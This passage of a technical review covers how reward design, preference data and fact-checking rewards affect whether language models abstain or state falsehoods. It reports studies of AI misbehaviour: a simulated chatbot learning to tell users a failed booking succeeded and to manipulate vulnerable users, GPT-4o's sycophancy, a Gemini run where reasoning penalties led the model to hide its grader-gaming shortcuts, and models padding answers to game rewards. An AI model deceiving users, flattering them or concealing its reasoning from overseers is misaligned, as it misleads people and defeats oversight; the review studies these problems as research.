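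*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) applies the pairing idea to software tools. The preferred response is to abstain when the tool a task needs is missing, and to use the tool correctly when it is available. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues made a quarter of their mathematics problems unanswerable. In one version of the training, the share of unanswerable problems that Qwen3-4B recognised rose from 6% to 74%, while its score on a 2024 mathematics competition stayed at 62.5%. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 66% to 29% and its right answers rose from 34% to 45%. No run left out the answerable problems, so these results don't show how much mixing the two kinds of problem contributed.

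Li and Gu varied the mixture and tested the results on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions. Training on more than a thousand mixed problems gave 77% correct abstentions and about 3 false ones. With only unanswerable problems, the figures were 83% and about 4, and with the payphone problem alone they were 86% and about 11. Adding answerable problems therefore did little to prevent false abstentions and reduced correct ones. This may be because the frozen copy was instructed to answer whatever was answerable, which already guarded against false abstentions. Ordinary "I don't know" labels come with no such instruction.

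The content of the answered examples matters as well as their number. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues held the training data at 302 refusals and 1,777 answers and varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers the model knew.

| Known claims in the answers | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Claims supported, among those made |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
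| 0% | 4 | 39% |

The same 302 refusals had almost no effect when the other examples taught the model to state things it didn't know. The answers also became somewhat shorter as the share of known claims fell, which may account for part of the difference, but it hardly seems enough to explain a drop from 214 refusals to 13.

How many abstentions to include is less certain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that R-Tuning labels left a small model abstaining about 60% of the time, before a further stage of reinforcement learning. They compared these labels with putting "I don't know" on a random 30% of questions. On mathematics, the random labels led to 35% right and 26% wrong, against 21% and 34% for the R-Tuning labels. They attribute the R-Tuning labels' worse result to too many abstentions, and suggest that abstentions make up 20% to 30% of the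 training examples. On medical questions, however, the R-Tuning labels did slightly better at λ = 1, with 47% right and 45% wrong, against 39% and 40% for the random labels. The test sets had only around 100 questions, so the suggested share is only a reasonable starting point.

Matching questions can add to the over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues trace part of it to nearly identical questions with opposite labels, and matched pairs look like this on the surface. They found that selecting questions by the model's certainty as well as its accuracy reduced these conflicts. The two questions in a pair should therefore be similar in topic and wording but differ widely in how often the model gets them right. Napoleon's and Kalai's birthdays make a useful pair because the model gets the first right 19 times out of 20 and the second 0 times. Two birthdays with scores of 14 and 16 out of 20 would fall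 on opposite sides of the threshold at λ = 3, but the difference could easily be chance, and the model would learn almost nothing from it.

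## Learned reward models that favour plausible answers

Preference pairs can train a chatbot directly, or they can train a reward model, which then scores responses to any prompt, including prompts that no rater has seen. But the reward model's scores follow the raters' choices, and raters may choose an answer because it reads well.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score, R(x, y). Developers usually fit these scores with the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it sets

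P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ( R(x, A) − R(x, B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( R(x, B) − R(x, A) ) )

Here σ is the same function as in direct preference optimisation. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of

−log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

over all the comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the other one. If many raters compare the same two responses, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 70–30 split gives a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points, and a 95–5 split gives 2.94.

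An answer's truth affects its score only through the raters' choices. Suppose 100 raters compare "3 July" with "I don't know" as answers to the question about Kalai's birthday, and 40 of them miss the error and choose the date. If the other 60 all choose "I don't know", the false date scores 0.41 points lower. But some raters who notice the error may still prefer an attempted answer. If 15 of the 60 do, 55 raters choose the date, and it scores 0.20 points higher than "I don't know". Reinforcement learning would then favour guessing, however unlikely the chatbot is to be right.

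The false date can also score higher than "I don't know" when every rater who notices an error chooses "I don't know". A reward model that cannot distinguish Kalai's birthday from other dates may have to give right and wrong dates the same score. Suppose the raters also make 100 comparisons in which the date is right, and choose the date every time. Over all 200 comparisons, a date beats "I don't know" by 140 to 60, so the reward model scores any date 0.85 points higher than "I don't know".

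Even when the false date scores below "I don't know", the gap is too small. It reflects how many raters think the false date is worse, which is a poor measure of how much harm it does. The error penalty (λ) implied by the scores is the gap between "I don't know" and the false date, divided by the gap between the right date and "I don't know". If 95% of raters prefer the right date to "I don't know", the second gap is 2.94 points. With the false date 0.41 points below "I don't know", λ is 0.41/2.94, or about 0.14, and the chatbot earns more reward on average by answering whenever it has more than a 12% chance of being right. For λ to reach 3, the false date would have to score 8.8 points below "I don't know", which would take about 6,900 raters choosing "I don't know" for every one who chose the date.

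### Do raters and reward models favour confidence?

Raters seem to mind a refusal more than a falsehood. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most written by language models, while a separate group rated each text's overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The workers who marked errors also agreed much more about refusals than about factual errors, probably because checking a claim takes more effort than spotting a refusal.

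In another experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of the texts and found that the crowdworkers had missed factual errors, especially in the assertive texts. The workers thought the cautious texts contained more errors than texts written without such an instruction, when they contained fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, but the missed errors are stronger evidence of one.

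Raters may dislike doubt more than they like emphasis. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged wording predicts that raters would choose the plain wording more than 99% of the time.

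The raters whose comparisons trained that reward model had a much milder preference. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and slightly preferred plain texts to emphatic ones. The reward model may therefore have exaggerated their preference, although the openings named no city and so were unlike ordinary answers. Plain wording is also enough to mislead people. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

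In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 attached and the other with a score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether or not the response was good. This is the clearest evidence of a bias, because the copies differed only in their confidence scores, which rules out the explanation that hedged answers score badly because they are worse in other ways.

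All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer evidence is mostly indirect. In 2026, OpenAI still tested GPT-5.6 for answers that concealed uncertainty, but answers can do this for reasons unrelated to the reward model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as a judge in 2026, often passed over a real correction, but they didn't vary how confident the responses sounded. This evidence doesn't show whether the bias remains or how large it now is.

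Developers can run a small test on their own reward models. They could take 200 logged answers that reviewers have checked, half of them right, and write each one with and without hedging. The version without hedging should score higher than the hedged one when the answer is right, and lower when it is wrong. If it scores two points higher in both cases, the reward model is rewarding a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct.

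### Repairing the reward model

One fix is to replace the raters' votes with comparisons from verified deployment errors, such as the three pairs about the railway station's opening date. A reward model can learn from all three pairs because it scores a response only after the chatbot has given it, whereas in direct preference training the developer has to leave some out. A chatbot that is usually wrong will then score lower on average by answering than by saying "I don't know", provided the reward model scores wrong answers far enough below "I don't know".

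Correct labels help less on questions outside the log. In the birthday example, they would give 100 comparisons in which a right date beats "I don't know" and 100 in which a wrong date loses to it. If the reward model still can't tell right dates from wrong ones, it fits these comparisons best by scoring every date the same as "I don't know". That is better than giving every date a lead of 0.85 points, but it still gives the language model no reason to abstain.

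The developer could also give factual errors extra weight. If each comparison with a wrong date counts three times, "I don't know" wins by 300 to 100 and scores 1.10 points above any date. This would discourage guessing, but it would also penalise right answers that the reward model couldn't recognise as correct, so the chatbot might stop giving dates it knows.

A *margin* can show that some errors are worse than others. For a comparison that involves a factual error, the loss becomes

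−log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) − m )

When m is 3, a gap of three points produces the same loss as a gap of zero would without the margin, so training pushes the two responses' scores further apart. The developer could set a large margin for a wrong dose of medicine and a small one for a wrong opening date. Like extra weight, a margin helps only to the extent that the reward model can tell true claims from false ones.

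Leng and colleagues try to reduce the bias towards confidence directly, with two changes to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In some of the training prompts, they ask the chatbot to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer.

Their first variant, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each response from an existing comparison appears once with a random high score and once with a random low one. The loss is

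−log σ( R(x, y⁺, high) − R(x, y⁺, low) ) − log σ( R(x, y⁻, low) − R(x, y⁻, high) )

PPO-M teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on the response that raters chose and low confidence on the one they rejected. It needs no new labels, but if the raters chose a plausible falsehood, it teaches the reward model to favour confidence in that falsehood. Verified deployment errors would be a natural source of better response pairs.

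PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a score r̂ for the rest, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The chatbot then receives

r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the running average is 1 and a response scores 2. Stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 2.8, and stating 10% lowers it to 1.2. If the response scores 0 instead, 90% confidence gives −0.8 and 10% gives 0.8.

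Here too, the reward model's score determines what counts as a good answer, so a false but well-written response with a score of 2 still gets a higher reward for being confident. The formula also favours extremes. A chatbot does best by stating 100% confidence if its expected score is above the average and 0% otherwise, so it has no incentive to report a 70% chance of being right as 70%.

Leng and colleagues tested both variants on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the model's results when it answered without written reasoning, on multiple-choice questions about common sense and on TruthfulQA. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, is in percentage points.

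| Training | CommonsenseQA, right | Calibration error | TruthfulQA, right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 20.8 | 41.1% | 46.1 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 46.5% | 42.5 |
| Ordinary PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 22.2 | 44.1% | 54.8 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 47.0% | 39.9 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 44.6% | 34.9 |

The row with confidence prompts is the fairest comparison for PPO-M, because the two differ mainly in their reward models. PPO-M cut the calibration error by 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 15 on TruthfulQA. Ordinary PPO without such prompts had a slightly lower calibration error than the starting model on both tests, which fits poorly with the paper's general claim that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. In these results, calibration worsens when the biased reward model scores stated confidence directly.

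Both variants kept most of PPO's gains in general conversation. On MT-Bench, ordinary PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. Neither came close to eliminating overconfidence, though. On grade-school mathematics problems without written reasoning, the PPO-C model got about 10% right and had a calibration error of 80 points, so it must have claimed high confidence in most of its wrong answers. Leng and colleagues also did not measure abstention, which matters because a chatbot that gives a wrong birthday with 20% confidence is more honest than one that claims 100%, but still gives the user false information.

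A more direct approach keeps facts out of the preference score and adds a separate *factuality score*:

total reward = R(x, y) + w · F(x, y)

F might be −1 if a check finds a false claim and 0 otherwise. If w is 1, a false date that scored 0.20 points above "I don't know" now scores 0.80 below it. But a long, polished answer that contains a false claim but scored 2 points above "I don't know" would still score higher. The developer could raise w, or could discard the preference score when the check finds a serious error, so that style can't make up for it. The second option is safer against persuasive falsehoods but relies heavily on the check, because a true answer that fails it by mistake also loses its preference score.

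### When users' ratings become the reward

Adding scores together can also weaken a reward that was working, as OpenAI believes happened in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The company trains its chatbots on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement).

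In a made-up example, a user states a false belief. The main reward gives an honest correction one point more than agreement, while the ratings reward gives agreement two points more than the correction. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on the ratings reward, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement scores 0.2 points higher, although each reward still gives the two responses the same scores as before.

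OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, problems with the model's behaviour were clear, and late that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, and its other tests and the small trial with users generally looked good. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial than to the testers and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A trial that relies on users' approval is a poor check on a model trained to win that approval, because the trial and the training will miss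 the same faults.

This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it didn't come with results from the same update trained without the ratings signal. It also contains no figures for factual accuracy, so it's unclear whether the share of confident errors rose. In response to the episode, OpenAI promised to consider hallucination as a reason to block a launch, even when user trial results looked good. Until then, it had used hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

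Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced a more extreme version of the problem in simulations. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual responses. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. At other times, it tried to talk them out of the trip or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

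Ratings are especially likely to reward confident errors like the false booking confirmation, because the user is pleased at once and may discover the problem only at the airport, after leaving a thumbs-up.

In a simulated therapy setting, Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement, such as support for a wish to take drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward it, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random audit of 50 conversations would have a more than one-in-three chance of including none of these users. However, the simulation made them easier to recognise, because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

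Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These results show that a model can learn to deceive from ratings, but not how often this happens with real people, because another language model generated the simulated users' reactions, some of which were unrealistic by design.

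### Penalising confident wording

An accident at Google is a reason for caution about adding a penalty for sounding confident when a reward model favours assured prose. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for gaming the grader instead of doing the task properly accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

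Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model. Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions.

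The 61% figure may overstate the change in openness. If the signs of shortcuts tracked their actual number, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The change would then have come mostly from added shortcuts that the model didn't mention, and only partly from it mentioning fewer of the others.

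A penalty on confident wording could fail in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 confident answers, 70 of them right. If training penalises every confident answer, the chatbot can avoid the penalty by adding "I may be wrong" to all 100. Its confident errors would fall from 30 to zero, but users would still receive 30 false answers and have no way to tell which ones to doubt.

The comparison with Google's accident has limits, because the penalty there applied to reasoning that developers read to find out what a model is doing. Changing the wording of a chatbot's final answer can be worthwhile in itself, since a well-placed hedge shows the user what to check. Google's result therefore doesn't count against penalising a confident answer that a reviewer has found to be false. Unlike a penalty on all confident wording, that penalty encourages the chatbot to distinguish reliable answers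 from guesses.

A penalty applied only to final answers can still affect the reasoning. In early experiments with simple tasks, the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its output also removed mentions of it from the reasoning. A reward model that gives lower scores to "I'm not sure" might likewise train expressions of doubt out of the reasoning, where a developer could otherwise have found them. The developer can check for this by comparing how often the reasoning expresses doubt before and after training, on questions that the chatbot gets wrong both times.

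## Rewards that check claims against sources

A learned preference score can be high for a false answer that reads well. A developer can instead base the reward on evidence by comparing each response with documents, usually in four steps. A language model splits the response into *claims*, statements that a reader could check separately. A search finds documents about each claim. Another model, the checker, judges whether the documents support the claim, contradict it or do neither. A formula then combines the verdicts into one reward.

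Suppose a model writes that a town's railway station opened in 1874 and that a local architect designed it. A town history gives 1878, which contradicts the first claim, but no document mentions the architect. If the developer counts unconfirmed claims as errors, the model loses reward for true statements that the search for sources failed to confirm. If only contradictions count, the model can invent an architect or a private person's birthday without penalty, because no source contradicts it.

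### How models can game the formula

Suppose a biography contains 8 true claims and 2 false ones. The table shows its score under three formulas, along with the scores of some revisions the model might make.

| Response | Share of claims that are true | Minus the number of errors | 1 if there are no errors, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 true, 2 false | 0.8 | −2 | 0 |
| The same, plus 10 easy truths | 0.9 | −2 | 0 |
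| The same, without the 2 false claims | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One safe claim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 by convention | 0 | 1 |

The corrected biography gets full marks under all three formulas, and so does a single safe claim such as "He was a lawyer". Under the first formula, adding a claim raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being true is higher than the current share. A response that scores 0.8 therefore gains from any added claim that is more than 80% likely to be true, including facts nobody asked for. The other two formulas don't reward padding, but they favor saying little because every extra claim might be wrong.

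*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount, ε, from the reward for every claim. A true claim then scores 1 − ε and a false one scores −ε, so including a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being true is above ε. Setting ε at 0.75 is equivalent to an error penalty (λ) of 3. This discourages guesses without making silence the best policy, but each easy truth still adds 0.25 points, so a model can raise its reward by padding unless something else checks relevance.

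*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models also learn to game rewards for faithfulness to supplied documents by copying from those documents, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere.

### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used the all-or-nothing formula. Their *binary retrieval-augmented reward* is 1 if nothing in the response contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Omissions, and claims the documents neither confirm nor contradict, do not lower the reward.

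The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues saved up to ten web pages in advance and dropped the prompt if they found fewer than three. During training, the system retrieved the eight most relevant passages for each new response, and the open model Qwen3-32B compared the response with them in one pass, without splitting it into claims. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), sampled eight responses to each prompt and made those that scored above the group's average more probable. If all eight responses contained contradictions, or none did, the reward had no effect on the model.

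The KL anchor keeps the model from saying as little as possible. In theory, the best policy under the anchor multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Every response with a reward of 1 gets the same multiplier, so error-free responses keep their relative proportions as probability moves away from responses with errors. For example, if the starting model gave a detailed, error-free answer three times as often as "I don't know", the ideal trained model would too.

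Real training only approximates this. In one experiment with β at 0.001, the model drifted towards short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented the drift. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without much harm, so the best value probably depends on the model. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to rate responses to general requests, and the last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

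| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Share-of-true-claims reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward cut the rate of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3%, and by 43.0% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. In biographies, the 8B model went from 30.0 claims per response to 13.6, mostly by dropping false ones, and the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

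The model also learned to abstain on short questions. On PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure subjects, it abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. (The paper's abstract gives these reductions as 44.4% and 21.7%, which are actually percentage points.) Right answers fell much less, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. When told to guess, the model did as well as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

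This is good evidence that the model abstained mostly where it would have been wrong. But about 60% of the PopQA answers it still gave were wrong, so at λ = 1 it would have scored higher by declining every question. The reward gives an abstention as much as a right answer, which puts the answer threshold at 1, so only the anchor keeps the model answering.

The prompts in the short-question tests also had an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues included such an instruction in half of their training prompts. When they left it out of the test prompts, the model stopped recognising unanswerable questions altogether. A developer should therefore test abstention with the instructions the model will get in real use.

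### Does partial credit help?

Chen and colleagues argue that a binary reward is harder to game because small changes of style can't earn partial credit. When they had the same checker rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead, the model exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles. In *MARCH* (2026), a strict reward also did better. Its zero-tolerance reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 39.8 to 59.0, compared with 51.9 for a reward based on the error rate. But Wang, Yang and colleagues found little difference between strict rewards and partial credit, though partial credit did slightly better on the accuracy of individual claims.

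Their main reward required every claim to have support, and they trained without a KL anchor. On questions about a supplied document, the share of Qwen3-4B's claims that were correct rose from 83.6% to 93.1%, but the number of claims per response fell from 8.5 to 4.2. Correct claims per response therefore fell from about 7.1 to 3.9. The missing anchor may explain some of this loss, although the reward and the test also differed from those of Chen and colleagues.

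Wang, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the model for making as many claims as it had before training. It made more claims but was the least accurate of the versions they compared. Their follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), instead lists the points that a useful answer to each question should cover. Rewarding the model only for covering those points improved coverage but weakened factual support, while strict factual rewards improved factual support but reduced coverage.

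### Meta's reward for detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from Meta, describes a reward meant to prevent both brevity and padding. For a response with T claims, of which F have support, it is

F/(T + 1) + a · log(1 + F) + b · J

The first term is close to the share of true claims, and the second rewards detail. J checks relevance and is 1 if a judge model prefers the response over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set the importance of detail and of the judge's preference.

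Meta added the relevance check after an early version gamed the reward by listing correct but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how different reward weights affected Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six tests. The win rate is how often a separate judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

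| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| With detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| With relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| With both (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| With both, more weight on detail (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

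Without the relevance term, rewarding detail improved both factual measures but made the answers worse, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. Meta set a to 0 for its main model, so that model gets no separate reward for detail. The relevance term preserved answer quality and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

This helps explain why AlpacaEval scores fell so far under the share-of-true-claims reward that Chen and colleagues tested. They don't mention a relevance term in that reward, so their experiment doesn't show that a binary reward is better than Meta's complete formula.

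The relevance term can also be too weak. In the biography with 8 true and 2 false claims, adding ten easy true claims raises the first term from 0.73 to 0.86. That gain of 0.13 is more than the 0.1 the model would lose if the judge then rejected the answer.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including Meta's. With their version of Meta's method, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. They used a tenth of Meta's training steps and trained only a small set of extra weights, so this is weak evidence against Meta's result. They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the resulting biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. But 36% was at the bottom of the range for the methods that wrote long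 answers, so although Meta's reward allowed padding, it didn't clearly cause more of it.

When Amatya and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of the five methods, none substantially improved factual accuracy. They did not test the binary reward.

### Baichuan-M3 and the timing of the penalty

In medicine, both padding and excessive caution can harm patients. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers found that a plain penalty on the error rate encouraged both. Their reward is

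R = R_task + g · R_fact

R_task is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the response meets a list of medical criteria. R_fact is the negative of the weighted share of claims that the checker found false or couldn't confirm. The system first groups claims with the same meaning, so that repeating a true claim in different words doesn't lower that share.

Each claim's weight is its greatest similarity in meaning to any sentence in the response. The weights are meant to penalize errors in a core diagnostic statement more than errors in marginal details, but calculating them involves no clinical judgement. An irrelevant fact with a sentence to itself would closely match that sentence and could get a high weight. A wrong dose might get a high or low weight depending on how its sentence is worded.

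The factor g turns the penalty on gradually as R_task rises from 0.75 to 0.95. It is less than 0.01 at the bottom of that range, 0.5 in the middle and more than 0.99 at the top. This is meant to let the model learn to give useful medical answers before it starts losing points for errors.

The gradual start creates a loophole: a slightly worse medical answer can earn a higher reward. If a fifth of a response's claims, by weight, are wrong or unconfirmed, a task score of 0.80 gives a total reward of about 0.785. Raising the task score to 0.90 with the same errors lowers the reward to about 0.715. This effect almost disappears at Baichuan-M3's actual error rates, which were much lower.

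The factual reward lowered the share of claims that the checker found false from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share it couldn't confirm from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a constant penalty reduced errors by a similar amount but severely damaged medical reasoning. The developers didn't report results for the weights and the gradual start separately, so either could be responsible for the improvement.

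They also compared the model's false claims with its answers to direct questions about the same facts. After training, a larger share of the remaining false claims matched those answers. This suggests that training mostly removed errors the model had the knowledge to avoid, so false beliefs accounted for a larger share of the errors that remained.

### A reward in a deployed support agent

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer support agent on past conversations about a company's referral programme. Human operators had often relied on records that the agent couldn't access, so about a quarter of the factual claims in their replies lacked full support in the agent's own sources. Imitating those replies could have taught the agent to make claims it couldn't check.

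The researchers rewarded the agent only for covering the operators' claims that its sources could confirm. The core of the reward is

p · (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the agent's claims that its retrieved evidence supports, and c measures how much of the operator's confirmed content it covers. If the response with 8 true and 2 false claims covers half of that content, it scores 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. Removing the errors raises this to 0.65. A single safe claim that covers a tenth of the content scores only 0.37, so saying little no longer pays.

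Both parts of the reward are necessary. In an earlier comparison, 76.7% of text answers from the agent rewarded for coverage alone contained a hallucination or broke a rule, compared with 24.8% from the agent rewarded for p alone. But the agent rewarded for p alone met the customer's need in only 61.8% of cases, compared with 86.8% for the agent rewarded for coverage alone.

The final version went into service. In a randomised test, 80.8% of its conversations closed without a human operator, compared with 63.3% of the old bot's, and fewer customers got in touch again within 48 hours. The old bot followed fixed procedures, so this test measures the effect of the whole new system rather than the reward alone. A better comparison for the reward is with the same model after supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. Human assessors found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the fine-tuned model's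 answers and 0.6% of the final agent's.

### When the checker is wrong

Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that an automatic checker had already judged. On the claims where the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. About a third of its rejections would therefore penalise the model for making a true claim.

Wrongly rejecting true claims is especially harmful under an all-or-nothing reward. If a checker rejects 5% of true claims, a response with one true claim passes 95% of the time, but a response with ten passes only about 60% of the time, so the model learns to say less. Counting only contradictions, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids many of these false alarms but lets through invented claims that the sources neither confirm nor contradict.

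The reward depends on the choice of sources as much as on the checker. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the measured share of true claims fell by about 20 percentage points. Passages from the article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. If a source is wrong or out of date, the reward teaches the model to repeat the error.

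Some errors are never checked. Baichuan-M3's training used a small model to extract claims, and this model found only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same responses. To save time, the system also reused earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings. This reduced searches by about 85%, but the developers warn that the system may treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in dosage, and such a difference can harm a patient.

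Shortcuts like this are tempting because checking is slow and expensive. A typical run by Chen and colleagues had about 2,000 steps with 128 responses each, or about 256,000 responses to check. VeriScore, the existing checking software that Meta adapted, took two minutes per response, so checking them one at a time would take almost a year. Meta's engineers cut the time per response to under five seconds by running searches and judgements in parallel, but the checker alone needed 32 high-end processors. Human checking would cost about $1 million, based on an estimate Meta quotes of $4 per response.

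### Testing the checker on deployment errors

Before training begins, the developer can test the checker with little effort by using verified errors from a deployment log. The checker should reject each false claim, such as "The station opened in 1874", and accept the corrected version, "The station opened in 1878". The developer should also add errors from random audits and correct answers that users flagged by mistake, which test for false alarms.

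When the checker fails, the developer can trace the cause. If the extraction step missed the claim, the extractor needs more training examples. If the search found nothing, the document collection may need another source. If the search found the right document but the checker misread it, the case can become a training example for the checker. The developer should keep some cases out of all these repairs and use them to test whether the repairs worked.

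To improve their support agent, Stoianov and colleagues grouped human operators' unconfirmed claims by cause. Editors and developers used the results to add missing rules and extend the agent's access to records. Assessors also reviewed 674 of the agent's answers and found errors such as confusing the customer who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The researchers turned these errors into 14 yes-or-no checks and kept the ten that the agent failed often, and significantly more often than human operators did. They then replaced a general score for following the rules with these ten checks and a penalty for missing the customer's need. This reduced the hallucination rate from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the agent answered more often.

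A better document collection won't help a checker verify facts that no available source records. The test set should therefore include questions about private people's birthdays, where "I don't know" should pass and any specific date should fail. A checker that looks only for contradictions will pass both answers.

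## Rewards that treat wrong answers as worse than abstentions

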